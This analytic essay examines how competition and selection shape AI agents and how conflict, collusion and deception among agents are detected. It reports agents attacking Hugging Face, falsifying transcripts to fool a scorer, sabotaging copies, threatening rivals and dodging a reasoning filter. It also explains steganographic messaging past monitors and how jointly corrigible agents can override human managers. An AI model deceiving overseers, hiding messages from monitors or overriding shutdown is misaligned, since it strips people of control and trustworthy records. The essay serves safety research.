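Wijk and colleagues found possible favouritism in a model they used for their investigation. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewing agent judged that the first reviewer might have been too harsh, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

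This could be leniency towards another AI system, or a model may take on the point of view of anyone whose reasoning it reads at length. Wijk and colleagues saw no evidence that either reviewer had deliberately played down the deception. Researchers could test for leniency by giving the model the same record twice, presented once as an AI agent's work and once as a human hacker's, and comparing its judgements.

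Similar doubts apply to experiments on AI-written text. In *AI–AI Bias*, Laurito and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between products, academic papers and films based on descriptions written by people or by language models. The models tended to prefer the options that a language model had described. Whatever its cause, this preference could disadvantage people who write their own text. But it doesn't necessarily show loyalty to other models. A model may find familiar phrasing clearer or more convincing, just as an editor may favour prose that resembles her own without knowing who wrote it.

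The way models behave when their instructions conflict is also hard to reconcile with a general loyalty to other AI systems. Copies of the same Claude model locked one another out of a shared machine, and agents running vending machines threatened to cut off their competitors' supplies. Ash sometimes helped other agents, but when a document told it to, it tried to persuade Flux to shut down. So far, the text an agent is given has been a much better predictor of how it treats other agents than the fact that they are also AI systems.

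## How competition selects which AI systems spread

One AI system can displace another without interacting with it. When an accountancy firm replaces one AI assistant with another, fewer instances of the first model run and more of the second. If thousands of firms make the same choice, everyone will deal with agents based on the second model more often, even if nobody wanted that.

### Variation, copying and unequal success

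The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, new ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes, and *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) applies them to web browsers. Internet Explorer got a reputation for being slow and insecure, so people switched to other browsers, and Microsoft based Internet Explorer's successor, Edge, on the same technology as Chrome, a rival browser. AI models seem to meet the conditions too, because they differ, developers reuse data and designs from earlier models, and some models attract far more users than others.

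Suppose there are two types of agent, A and B, whose numbers grow at constant rates r_A and r_B. If x is A's share of the total, it changes at the rate

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(r_A − r_B).

This is the replicator equation for two types, and it implies that the ratio of A's copies to B's grows exponentially at the rate r_A − r_B. If A starts with 10% of the population, the ratio starts at 1 to 9, and A reaches half the population when the ratio has grown ninefold. If r_A − r_B is 0.1 per month, this takes ln 9 / 0.1, or about 22 months, and A reaches 90% after about another 22 months.

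B doesn't have to shrink for this to happen. If A grows at 0.15 a month and B at 0.05, then 10 copies of A and 90 of B become about 270 of each in those first 22 months. B's developer would see use of its product triple while the product's share fell from 90% to about 50%.

If A's advantage is constant, B's share eventually falls to almost nothing. The two types can coexist if each has its own niche. For example, A might be better at writing code and B at checking contracts, so A's advantage shrinks as fewer programmers are left to win over. If the advantage is 0.1 − 0.25x, where x is A's share of the population, it reaches zero when A has 40%. A's share grows when it is below that level and shrinks when it is above, so it settles there.

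A type's advantage can also grow with its share, as when agents of type A work smoothly only with each other. If A's advantage is 0.25x − 0.1, where x is A's share, A dies out if it starts at 30% but takes over if it starts at 50%. The winner then depends on the starting shares and may not be the better type.

Selection can also produce the bad outcome of a prisoner's dilemma without any agent reasoning about its choice. Suppose that in the shared server example from the start, 10% of agents flood, the rest wait, and they meet in random pairs. The flooders complete 8.3 jobs on average and the others 5.5. If operators keep copying whichever agents complete the most jobs, flooding spreads until every agent floods and completes only 2.

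In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Harry Law (2026) tell a similar story about a hundred fishing boats that hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that carry on come home with a catch. Bariach and Law ask how many captains will turn back next time. The bad habit can spread without any boat reproducing, because captains can imitate one another.

### Who does the selecting

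Buyers choose between AI systems based on what they can see. Hendrycks points out that a system may spread because it appears useful, even if it is not. A system may also survive because it is inconvenient to remove. A company that needs to cut one of its two agents will probably cut the one it can switch off without disrupting anything.

Buyers of AI agents don't bear all the costs of their choices. A shopkeeper comparing two pricing agents sees that one earns more, but may not know or mind that it does so by colluding with a neighboring shop's agent. The customers who pay the higher prices have no say in which agent the shopkeeper buys.

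Developers decide which models to release, withdraw and build on. They also copy their competitors, which lets a trait pass from one company's models to another's.

Training selects among the behaviours of a single model by rewarding some and not others. In a boat-racing game that Hendrycks describes, the designers rewarded an agent for hitting targets along the course, expecting this to make it finish quickly. Instead, the agent learned to circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished, but it scored higher than agents that followed the course.

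AI agents themselves influence which systems spread when they choose which agents to hire, which tools to use or whose notes to reuse. If language models make more purchases, their tendency to prefer products described by other language models could affect which sellers survive.

The people who select AI systems can disagree about what they want. A customer may want an agent that drives the hardest possible bargain, while its developer wants to avoid a scandal. So we can't predict which traits will spread just from knowing that selection is happening.

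### Why selection might favour selfish systems

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AI systems would probably be selfish. By selfish he means behaving in ways that help a system spread, often at the expense of others. This requires no selfish intention, just as a cuckoo doesn't need one to lay its eggs in another bird's nest.

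His argument depends on constraints being a handicap. One company might tell its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, and it can also break the law when that is profitable. If it uses this option well, its company makes more money and other companies copy it.

But a constraint can be an advantage if others can verify it. A supplier may offer better terms to an agent it knows can't cheat, for the same reason binding commitments help in bargaining. Hendrycks's argument works best where cheating is hard to detect or the victims can't take their business elsewhere.

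He also argues that the forces that make animals cooperate would do little to protect people. Reciprocity lasts only while each side has something to offer, and people may eventually have little to offer much more capable systems. Kin selection, in which genes spread by making their carriers help relatives, would favour other AI systems over people. Under the usual rule, a tendency to help a relative spreads if the relative's benefit multiplied by relatedness exceeds the helper's loss. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, but exact copies have a relatedness of 1, so a tendency to help copies would spread whenever the benefit exceeded the loss.

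By that reasoning, copies of one model should be unusually good allies, yet copies of Claude sabotaged one another over the Python backend. The argument could still hold, because nobody has selected Claude models over many generations for helping their copies. Hendrycks also warns that evolution could leave AI systems in perpetual conflict with one another, so his argument is a better guide to how they might treat people than to how they would treat each other.

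The broad definition of selfishness causes a further problem. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, counts an AI system as behaving selfishly if it helps people build AI that is more intelligent but harder for them to interpret. Hendrycks often counts a system as selfish when it automates a task and puts a person out of work. Competition clearly favours some systems that are selfish in this sense. The more alarming conclusion, that competition favours systems that lie to their developers or resist being switched off, doesn't follow from this.

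### Firms that crowd people out

Competition could also harm people without producing an AI system that seeks power. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) tells a story in which companies buy software to help managers make decisions. The software soon does most of the managing, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade mainly with one another because they can negotiate faster that way, and eventually they need nothing from outside their own network.

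At first people benefit from plentiful, cheap goods. Regulators struggle to keep up with the companies, and harm is hard to prove in court when prices are so low. By the time people realise that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies then gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

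Critch retells the story with the engineers automated before the managers, and again with banks that keep up by automating themselves. The ending doesn't change, because the competitive pressure is the same each time. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it doesn't much matter who walks in front. Correcting one company's AI may achieve little if another company takes the first one's place.

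The AI systems in the story may simply be badly aligned, but systems that served their owners faithfully could also take part, even though their owners also need breathable air. Suppose every board reviews its automated chief executive's decisions once a week, and these reviews slow the company down. The boards then face a prisoner's dilemma and all drop the reviews, so a chief executive that stops consulting its board is following instructions.

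How quickly such pressure works depends on how much looking after people slows a company's growth. If it lowers growth by 0.1 a month, companies that don't look after people go from 10% of the economy to half in 22 months. At 0.001 a month, the same change takes about 183 years, which leaves plenty of time to agree on rules. Critch's story holds only if the effect on growth is large or the rules keep failing, and it doesn't establish either.

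### Programs that evolve against one another

Researchers can watch selection directly by letting programs compete. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a project by MIT and the AI company Sakana AI, used Core War, a programming game from 1984. In the game, small programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer and try to crash one another. Any warrior can overwrite any part of the memory, including another warrior's code. Some scatter instructions that cause crashes throughout the memory, some copy themselves, and others search for an opponent before attacking.

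GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the warriors and proposed changes to them. At each step of a battle, the surviving warriors shared a fixed reward, so a warrior did best by surviving for long and eliminating its opponents early. To preserve variety, the search kept the best warrior of each behavioural type instead of only the best overall. When the researchers removed this rule, the results got worse, especially in later rounds.

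In one experiment, Kumar and colleagues evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. Together, the evolved warriors could beat or tie with 96% of the human-written warriors, but the average evolved warrior could beat or tie with only 28%, because most were specialized against a single opponent.

The researchers then ran 96 longer contests in which each new warrior had to defeat the winners of earlier rounds. Later winners did better on average against human-written warriors they had never faced. When new warriors faced all the earlier winners instead of only the latest one, there were 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

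Winners from separate contests also became more alike in how they performed against the same opponents, although their code remained as varied as before. The effect was weak and appeared only when the researchers combined many contests. Still, it suggests that agents from different developers might come to act alike because they face similar competition, even if the developers don't copy each other.

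The most successful warriors tended to split into many parallel processes, and an opponent had to stop all of them. This looks like the self-preservation that Hendrycks expects, but the researchers explicitly rewarded surviving and eliminating rivals. The experiment shows what selection can produce under that reward, but buyers of office software use different criteria. The older warriors also stayed the same, whereas real competitors would keep adapting.

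Tierra, an earlier simulation that Kumar and colleagues mention, is closer to the situation that worries Hendrycks. Its programs copied themselves and competed for processor time, and parasites emerged among them.

### Do surviving swarms become more ambitious?

Selection could also act on groups of agents. Anderson argues that swarms operating against people's wishes will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that start them. He gives three mechanisms, which he calls formation, drift and selection.

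An agent with an ambitious goal is more likely to get stuck alone, so it has more reason to seek help. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face fit this account only partly, because they were stuck on assigned tasks and not on ambitious goals of their own. Anderson expects that as agents become more capable, the ones that still get stuck will be those attempting the most.

Drift would happen inside a swarm. If agents occasionally pick up new goals, the agents with more ambitious goals will try harder to influence others, and those goals may spread. Anderson calls this more speculative, and the OpenAI swarm provides no support for it, since its agents were still trying to pass their test after days of work.

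The selection mechanism works only if something eliminates swarms. Suppose there are 50 covert swarms and 50 careless ones, and each month monitoring catches and eliminates 20% of the covert ones and 80% of the careless ones. After two months, 32 covert swarms and 2 careless ones remain. The covert share has risen from half to about 94%, although no swarm has changed its behaviour.

Anderson notes that the OpenAI agents set up a message board again after the company had unknowingly erased the first one. This shows persistence, but selection over generations also requires the later swarm to inherit something from the earlier one. If the new agents knew nothing about the old board, the same model may have had the same idea twice. Anderson suggests that swarms could affect later ones through training, because some OpenAI models interacted with the swarm while they were being trained and accounts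 of the incident will almost certainly end up in future training data. He doesn't expect a large effect from one incident, but thinks repeated ones could reinforce the tendency.

He calls the evidence from the incident mixed, which seems right. The argument that surviving swarms will be more covert is fairly convincing. The argument that they will also be more ambitious is weaker, because a swarm that takes a little spare computing power may escape notice for years, while one that attacks another company gives that company a reason to investigate. The swarms that survive monitoring might therefore be covert but have modest goals.

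### Breeding for restraint

Developers choose which models to build on, much as breeders choose which animals to mate. This is the main objection that the philosophers Boudry and Friederich raise against Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine*. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions, but dog breeding meets them too, and it has produced many docile and obedient breeds because breeders did not breed from aggressive dogs.

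Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. He uses the broad one, which includes breeding, to show that selection applies to AI. He then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody is choosing. Engineers created GPT-5; it didn't emerge from copies of GPT-4 competing in the wild. They make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas from any model they like, so AI development differs considerably from the slow build-up of small inherited variations.

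Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that breeding doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for being lethal. But developers can also select for restraint. Opus 4.8 behaved better towards its competitors after Anthropic dropped some of the training it blamed for earlier models forming cartels and making threats.

The objection loses its force if AI systems start copying themselves without human control, which Boudry and Friederich call going feral. They agree with Hendrycks that this would be very dangerous. Even then, selection might not be blind, because sufficiently capable systems could plan their own development.

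Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued in PNAS in April 2026 that AI capable of Darwinian evolution could become a serious threat. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute involved in the work, said such systems may soon emerge. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares one of the paper's scenarios to how bacteria acquire antibiotic resistance by taking genes from unrelated bacteria. An AI system might similarly work out what it needs to replicate, then find and add the code. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry accept that controlling AI reproduction as breeders do would reduce the danger, but they think a system could still escape.

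Boudry replied in the same journal in July, describing AI in his title as "Domesticated, not feral" (cited in prior probability, *Is evolvable AI a threat?*). He still takes selection seriously, and in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) he calls it a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures. He thinks the worry about selection has a firmer basis than the better-known argument that almost any goal gives an intelligent system a reason to protect itself and seek power.

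Domestication works only if breeders can recognise the trait they want to remove. An AI system that understood how its developers select models might hide its selfishness from them. Boudry and Friederich reply that this objection assumes the system is already selfish. For natural selection to have made it selfish, the trait would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and responding effectively. Boudry and Friederich know of no compelling reason to expect that.

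Concealment could spread without any system planning it if some selfish systems happen to be harder to detect. Suppose the growth rate of selfish systems is 0.1 a month higher than that of other systems, but developers withdraw them at a rate of 0.15 a month. Their share of the population then falls from 10% to 1% in about four years. If developers withdraw a less detectable kind at only 0.02 a month, that kind keeps an advantage of 0.08 a month and could grow from 10% to half the population in a little over two years.

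## Why rivalry among AI systems is hard for people to see

Developers can withdraw a harmful AI system only if they notice the harm. A person whom an agent cheats may complain, but when an agent cheats another agent, the cheated agent's principal may see only a late delivery or a low profit and not know that a rival caused it. Agents can also act too fast for people to follow, produce more records than people can read, communicate in unfamiliar ways, coordinate without exchanging messages, and leave false records.

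### Events that end before anyone can react

Stock markets are a good place to study speed, because trading programs have competed there for years. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, analysed millisecond-scale market data and found many extreme events that lasted less than a second. They argued that the market had abruptly entered an all-machine phase in which people could no longer intervene in time, and that these events were more than faster versions of ordinary price swings. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), a preprint, makes the same argument using prices from 2006 to 2011, and reports crashes that lasted under 650 milliseconds and upward spikes that lasted under 950.

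In a University of Miami press release, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), Johnson said that the programs tend to adopt the same behaviour and form a "cyber mob" that attacks one part of the market.

Someone watching the price sees a sudden jump or drop, but not which programs placed or cancelled orders, or why. Even the sequence of trades can be unclear, because exchanges report trades to the rest of the market slightly after they happen. *To slow, or not to slow?* (2017) shows waves of successive trades that reached the wider market at the same moment. An observer who relies on those reports can't tell which trade came first, or which program was responding to which.

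*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) later offered a less dramatic explanation. Henrichs and his colleagues studied 100 heavily traded American stocks in 2014 and 100 in 2021, and counted an event whenever a price moved in one direction by more than 0.8%, over more than ten trades, in less than 1.5 seconds. They think the main cause is a brief lack of liquidity, meaning too few offers near the current price. Suppose someone wants to sell 1,000 shares at about $100. If buyers are waiting to take 5,000 at $99.99, the price hardly moves. If they want only 200 at that price and the next offer is $99, the same sale pushes the price down by 1%.

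The data fit this explanation fairly well. The biggest jumps tended to occur when trading volume was small, and the gap between the best buying and selling prices widened before an event. Most events came just after the main trading session opened or after it closed, when offers are building up or disappearing. Henrichs and colleagues conclude that it doesn't matter whether fast programs, slower programs or people are trading, since any of them can cancel an offer.

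This weakens the idea of a mob without refuting it. Programs may cancel their offers in response to other programs' cancellations, in which case their interaction contributes to the lack of liquidity. Henrichs and colleagues don't rule out other mechanisms, and say complete order records would help. The number of events doesn't settle the question either. Its rise from 526 in 2014 to 1,461 in 2021 may not reflect a growing problem with machines, because 492 of the 2021 events happened on a single day, 444 of them in American Airlines shares, during a short squeeze, when traders who had bet on falling prices rushed to buy.

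Agents built on language models are much slower than trading programs, but they can still act faster than the organisations responsible for them. According to Wijk and colleagues, an agent first found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July, a Saturday. By that afternoon, about 700 agents were taking part in the attack. A person could have followed any one of their actions, but only if they were watching at the time.

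### More records than anyone can read

AI agents leave much better evidence of their motives than trading programs do, because they write out their reasoning, but it is difficult to read it all. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If the average was 2 million tokens, the transcripts contained roughly 2 billion words, which would take one person about 65 years to read full-time. AI models could process the same text in under seven minutes at 400 million tokens a minute, the highest rate OpenAI allowed the investigators.

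The AI readers that the investigators used were often unreliable. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The AI readers also wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was hard to check. Wijk and colleagues think that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes. They noticed no deliberate lies, but they couldn't rule them out.

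Someone can summarize every transcript accurately and still miss a conflict between agents. One transcript may show agent A restoring a file that had changed unexpectedly, and another may show agent B doing the same. Each action looks reasonable until someone compares the transcripts and sees that A and B are undoing each other's work. A set of 1,300 transcripts has about 844,000 possible pairs to compare, and a conflict may involve more than two agents.

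A keyword search leaves investigators with fewer transcripts to read, but it also determines what they will find. OpenAI assembled the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample helps investigators reconstruct the attack, but it is nearly useless for estimating how many agents stayed out of it. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 transcripts, partly overlapping with the first set, from agents whose records mentioned the message board. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the messages. This was a good check because starting from the messages could reveal agents that the search had missed.

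### Messages that outsiders misread

The agents on the board wrote in a kind of English. The message used to press KAM1196A to go through with its risky experiment included the words "you are firstflagPOISONED so NO scoring value loss but oracle saves hundreds". An outsider who didn't know what the group meant by "poisoned" would struggle to follow it.

Even the investigators first misread "PHASEONE" on the board as a stage of a large project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. This was a serious mistake about the group's structure, because it made hundreds of assignments from one apparent coordinator look like a plan that everyone shared.

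Familiar signals can be misleading too. Volunteers on Wikipedia run bots, simple programs that do repetitive jobs such as repairing links. A revert undoes someone else's change by restoring an earlier version of the page. When people keep reverting each other, they are usually having an argument.

Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017), in *Even good bots fight*, applied this measure to bots active on 13 language editions of Wikipedia between 2001 and 2010. Bots on the English edition reverted other bots 105 times each on average, compared with 3 times for people. Pairs of bots also reverted each other more evenly than pairs of people did, sometimes for years. The paper described these exchanges as sterile "fights" between programs that were meant to help.

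The study also cautioned that bots make far more edits than people and that a smaller proportion of their edits are reverts. Most of the apparent disagreement came from bots that maintained links between language editions. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor*, Taha Yasseri, one of the researchers, said the bots' antagonism was surprising because they weren't competing and all had the same goal.

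Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, found that most of this activity wasn't antagonistic. They traced the history of individual edits, including some to an old page address that sends readers to the article on relations between Japan and the United States. In February 2009 an editor added spaces around the dash in the article's title, and a bot called Xqbot updated the old address to point to the new title. About seven months later another editor removed the spaces. A second bot, DarknessBot, updated the address again, which restored exactly what had been there before Xqbot's edit.

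The log correctly shows one bot undoing another's work, but it omits that both bots were running the same code to do the same job and that the only disagreement was between two people about a dash.

The scale of an event can be just as misleading. In March 2013 a bot called Addbot reverted 146,614 edits by other bots in 20 days. It was removing links that a new central database had made unnecessary, and Wikipedia's approvals group had authorised the work. Geiger and Halfaker first tell this as the story of a robot rampage and then explain that it was authorised.

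Researchers found 561,936 cases of one bot reverting another in articles across seven language editions of Wikipedia up to 2016. In 93.9% of these cases, the reverted bot never responded on the same page. The median time between an edit and its reversal was 62 days. They estimate that at most 4% of the reverts were real conflicts between bots, and more likely about 0.5%.

The two papers seem to disagree about whether bots answered each other's reverts because the researchers counted reverts differently. Tsvetkova and colleagues followed each pair of bots across the encyclopedia, while Geiger and Halfaker looked at each pair on one page at a time. Suppose Xqbot undoes one DarknessBot edit on each of 50 pages, and DarknessBot undoes one Xqbot edit on each of 50 others. Across the encyclopedia, this is a balanced exchange of 100 reverts, but neither bot responded to the other's revert on any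 single page.

Geiger and Halfaker make the better case about what the bots were doing because they found out why the edits happened. Both had contributed to Wikipedia for over ten years and had worked for the foundation that runs it. That experience helped them interpret the records, though it may also have inclined them to think well of the system. Newcomb and Mangane's smaller study, *Are Bots Ravaging Online Encyclopedias?*, supports them. Newcomb and Mangane examined four bots over three weeks in January 2019 and found some malfunctions but no conflict between bots. However, three weeks is too short to reveal a slow conflict, and some bots run only once every month or two.

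### Messages hidden on purpose

OpenAI's agents put their messages where nobody expected any, but did little to disguise them. The messages all began with the same two letters, which let the investigators separate about 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files, from the roughly 20 million on the service.

An agent could hide a message better by encoding it in innocent text, which is called steganography. For example, if an agent can word each sentence of a report in four equally natural ways, each sentence can carry two bits of information. Fifty sentences can then carry 100 bits, enough for about 20 letters. A monitor sees an ordinary report because it lacks the code for interpreting the wording choices.

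Two agents would need to share such a code. Copies of one model might conceivably invent the same one without discussing it, since they often come up with the same names and titles. But at two bits a sentence, sending a one-kilobyte file would take about 4,000 sentences, and the agents on OpenAI's board shared thousands of files. A hidden signal such as "attack now" or "keep the price up" is therefore a more realistic worry than a hidden project on that scale.

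The 2026 incidents suggest that agents may want to disguise what they write, but they don't show that agents have a working hidden code. Some of Anthropic's maths agents changed their vocabulary because they thought a filter was scanning their reasoning. In the OpenAI case, the investigators and an OpenAI researcher examined the other 18.8 million entries on the service and concluded, based partly on a random sample that GPT-5.6 Sol selected, that these didn't look like deliberate communication. This kind of check should find plain messages but could miss well-disguised ones.

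The agents also exchanged information in several other places, including outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned communication through the shared software service. Wijk and colleagues found this plausible but didn't check it carefully. The estimate leaves out any channels that nobody has discovered.

Researchers can test for a hidden signal between two agents without knowing the code. They can give agent B either agent A's original report or a version that another model has reworded to mean the same thing. If B consistently behaves differently with the two versions, A's wording probably carried information beyond its plain meaning. The rewording might have changed the emphasis by accident, so the test works best with several different rewordings. Rewording is also a simple defence, because it scrambles any message that depends on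 exact wording.

### Agreement without messages

After Anthropic's sellers lost their private channel, they coordinated only by watching one another. When agents coordinate this way, an observer has only their prices as evidence, and matching prices have several possible explanations.

Suppose two agents each charge $2.15 for a bottle of water, and an outsider doesn't know what they pay for it. The matching prices have several possible explanations, which lead to different predictions. The agents may be competing hard and paying $2.14 wholesale. They may each pay $1.50 and add 43%, having independently chosen the same markup because they are copies of one model. Or each may keep its price high because it expects the other to punish a price cut.

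| | Cost per bottle | Other seller's response if an experimenter cuts one price to $2.05 for a week | Effect of hiding the sellers' prices from each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | $2.14 | Stays at $2.15, because matching would lose money | Little change |
| Same markup | $1.50 | Stays at $2.15 | No change |
| Tacit collusion | $1.50 | Cuts its price, then returns to $2.15 | High price becomes hard to sustain |

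The outsider needs at least two of these comparisons. Comparing prices with costs distinguishes competition from the other explanations, but it doesn't show whether two sellers with high margins are responding to each other. The price cut helps to show this, and Calvano and colleagues used the same test on their learning programs. A response to the cut isn't conclusive, because a shop that promises to match any lower price would also respond. The evidence of punishment is much stronger if the seller goes well below its rival's price and stops once the rival has raised its price again.

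Customers pay $2.15 whether the sellers are colluding or using the same markup, but the remedies differ. Hiding the sellers' prices from each other might break up a tacit cartel. It would not help if the sellers are two copies of one model that independently choose the same markup. In that case, replacing one copy with a different model might help.

Real markets rarely allow such clean experiments, but some comparisons are possible. If petrol stations' margins rise after they adopt pricing software, researchers can compare stations that have competitors nearby with stations that don't. If margins rise by the same amount at both, the software may just be better at estimating what drivers will pay. If they rise only at stations with competitors, collusion is more likely.

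Measuring coordination in any group of agents requires a similar baseline. Suppose two copies that have never been in contact choose the same price in 60% of trials, and two copies that can observe each other do so in 65%. Contact adds only 5 percentage points, but without the isolated copies for comparison, a researcher might attribute the full 65% to contact.

Definitions can matter as much as baselines. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model search the transcripts for agents interested in falsifying their own records. At least 20% of the agents met a strict definition, while about 50% met earlier, looser ones. Neither figure is wrong, but headlines reporting "half of the agents" and "a fifth" would describe rather different groups.

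### Records that agents can change

A readable record can still be false. In July 2016, a Wikipedia bot called CyberBot II was supposed to repair references to dead web pages, but a bug made it delete parts of those references. AnomieBOT put the missing parts back. The two bots reverted each other 396 times, including 41 times on one page in four days. Throughout, CyberBot II labelled its edits "Rescuing 1 sources". Its developer had written that label to describe the bot's intended task, so anyone who read only the labels would have thought that CyberBot II was helping and AnomieBOT was interfering.

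CyberBot II's label was an honest mistake, but some of OpenAI's agents deliberately falsified their records. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they evaluated. Those transcripts showed an action or a result that differed from what had happened. All the examples they found were small tests and easy to spot.

The true number is probably somewhat higher, because the automated search missed several cases that the investigators knew about from other evidence. If a search finds four out of five cases already known from other evidence, then 96 detected cases would suggest a total of about 120. This estimate works only if the undetected cases are about as easy to find as the known ones, and a skilled forger's cases would be harder to find.

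The investigators acknowledge that a sufficiently ambitious falsification might leave no trace in the transcript. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because they would expect to see attempts between crude tests and a perfect forgery, and they found none. This argument is reasonable for the days they studied but weaker for the board, because OpenAI copied its contents on 20 July, and by 19 July agents had gained administrator rights that probably let them edit or delete messages. Wijk and colleagues doubt that agents altered much, since the agents had little reason to, but they can't rule it out.

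The records also had innocent gaps. Most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, often because its virtual machine had restarted. The investigators think they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts gave approximate start and stop times for each agent but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct those and check their method against 20 exact times from OpenAI. Small timing errors can make it hard to tell which of two agents attacked first, though they have little effect on message counts.

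The agents' written reasoning seems to have held up better as evidence. They showed little interest in changing it, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it too. The investigators don't know why. OpenAI tries not to train its models on that reasoning, so the agents may never have learned to worry about who reads it. If so, the reasoning is valuable evidence for now, but another developer's agents might treat it differently.

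### Rivalry that nobody looked for

People can miss a conflict between agents even when the agents don't try to hide it. In April 2010, two Wikipedia bots, Mathbot and FrescoBot, began undoing each other's edits to the format of links. FrescoBot shortened Mathbot's links whenever it ran, and Mathbot's next daily update restored the longer form. All the edits were public, but nobody noticed until October 2012, after the bots had reverted each other 41 times. The developers had no real disagreement, and one of them fixed the problem once someone raised it.

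OpenAI's agents were more deceptive, but they were mostly trying to deceive the automated scorer. In every case Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that wrote about falsifying their transcripts were trying to fool the scorer and didn't mention people. They discussed their plans openly in their reasoning and on the board. A forged transcript also misleads human readers, but anyone who had read the board in its first few hours would have found agents asking each other how to cheat.

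Finding no conflict in agents' records means very little if nobody has compared the records, but a lot if somebody has compared them carefully and the agents couldn't alter them. If the agents could alter them to hide a conflict and had a reason to, even a careful search may prove little, and investigators need evidence the agents couldn't reach, such as the records of the company they were dealing with.

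Looking harder also produces more false alarms. Suppose 0.5% of reverts between bots are real conflicts, as Geiger and Halfaker estimate, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the routine ones. Out of 100,000 reverts, it would correctly flag 450 and wrongly flag 4,975, so only about 8% of the flagged reverts would be real conflicts. Geiger and Halfaker narrowed their own search to pairs of bots that had reverted each other more than once on the same page, with less than 180 days between an edit and its reversal. After they removed the kinds of edits they knew were routine, about 3,000 of more than half a million reverts remained as possible conflicts.

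## Rules and institutions for dealings between AI agents

Since harmful dealings between agents are so hard to detect afterwards, it would help to prevent them. Developers may not achieve this by making sure that each agent behaves well on its own, because a group of well-behaved agents can still behave badly, even on something as basic as letting people switch them off.

### Two agents and one off switch

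An agent is corrigible if it accepts correction or shutdown by the people responsible for it. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, prove that agents that are each corrigible on their own can stop being corrigible when they are put together.

Suppose an agent controls an advertising campaign but isn't sure what it is worth. The agent can launch the campaign without permission, scrap it, or wait for a manager to decide. If the manager never made mistakes, waiting would be at least as good as launching, because the manager would stop only a harmful campaign. But managers make mistakes, so an agent that is confident enough in the campaign will prefer to launch it.

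In the model, the agent's beliefs about the campaign's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. β measures how error-prone the manager is. The agent waits if μ is between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β. If σ and β are both 1, these limits are −0.5 and 0.5, so an agent that expects the campaign to be worth 0.48 will wait.

Suppose two agents, A and B, each control a campaign. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the total value is 0.4 times the value of A's plus 0.6 times the value of B's. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 alone and the other's −0.48. The table shows the value each agent expects. It omits scrapping, which is never an agent's best choice here.

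| | B launches | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A launches** | A −0.10, B 0.10 | A 0.41, B 0.03 |
| **A waits** | A −0.18, B 0.39 | A 0.39, B 0.40 |

A does better by launching, whatever B does. B would wait if A did, but since A will launch, B launches too. Each launches because, if it waited, the manager might run only the other campaign, which it expects to lose money. So both override the manager, although each would have expected more if both had waited.

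An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues used a simpler example, in which two countries have AI systems that respond to cyberattacks. If both systems wait for human approval, each gets a payoff of 6, and if both act without it, each gets 3. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria, so the result depends on trust. A system should wait only if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other will wait too.

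Corrigibility carries over to the group if the values of the agents' actions add together, but even a small interaction between the actions can prevent this. Suppose one of two agents expects its campaign to be worth 0.4, so it would wait if it were alone, but running both agents' campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15. If the other agent launches, the first agent's campaign adds an expected 0.55, which is above the limit, so it launches too.

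The proof shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. The agents in the model choose simultaneously, can't communicate, and don't revise their opinions even though each knows what the other believes. They can also override the manager. If the advertising software required the manager's approval for every launch, neither agent could act first, and the problem would disappear.

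### Organisations that behave worse than their members

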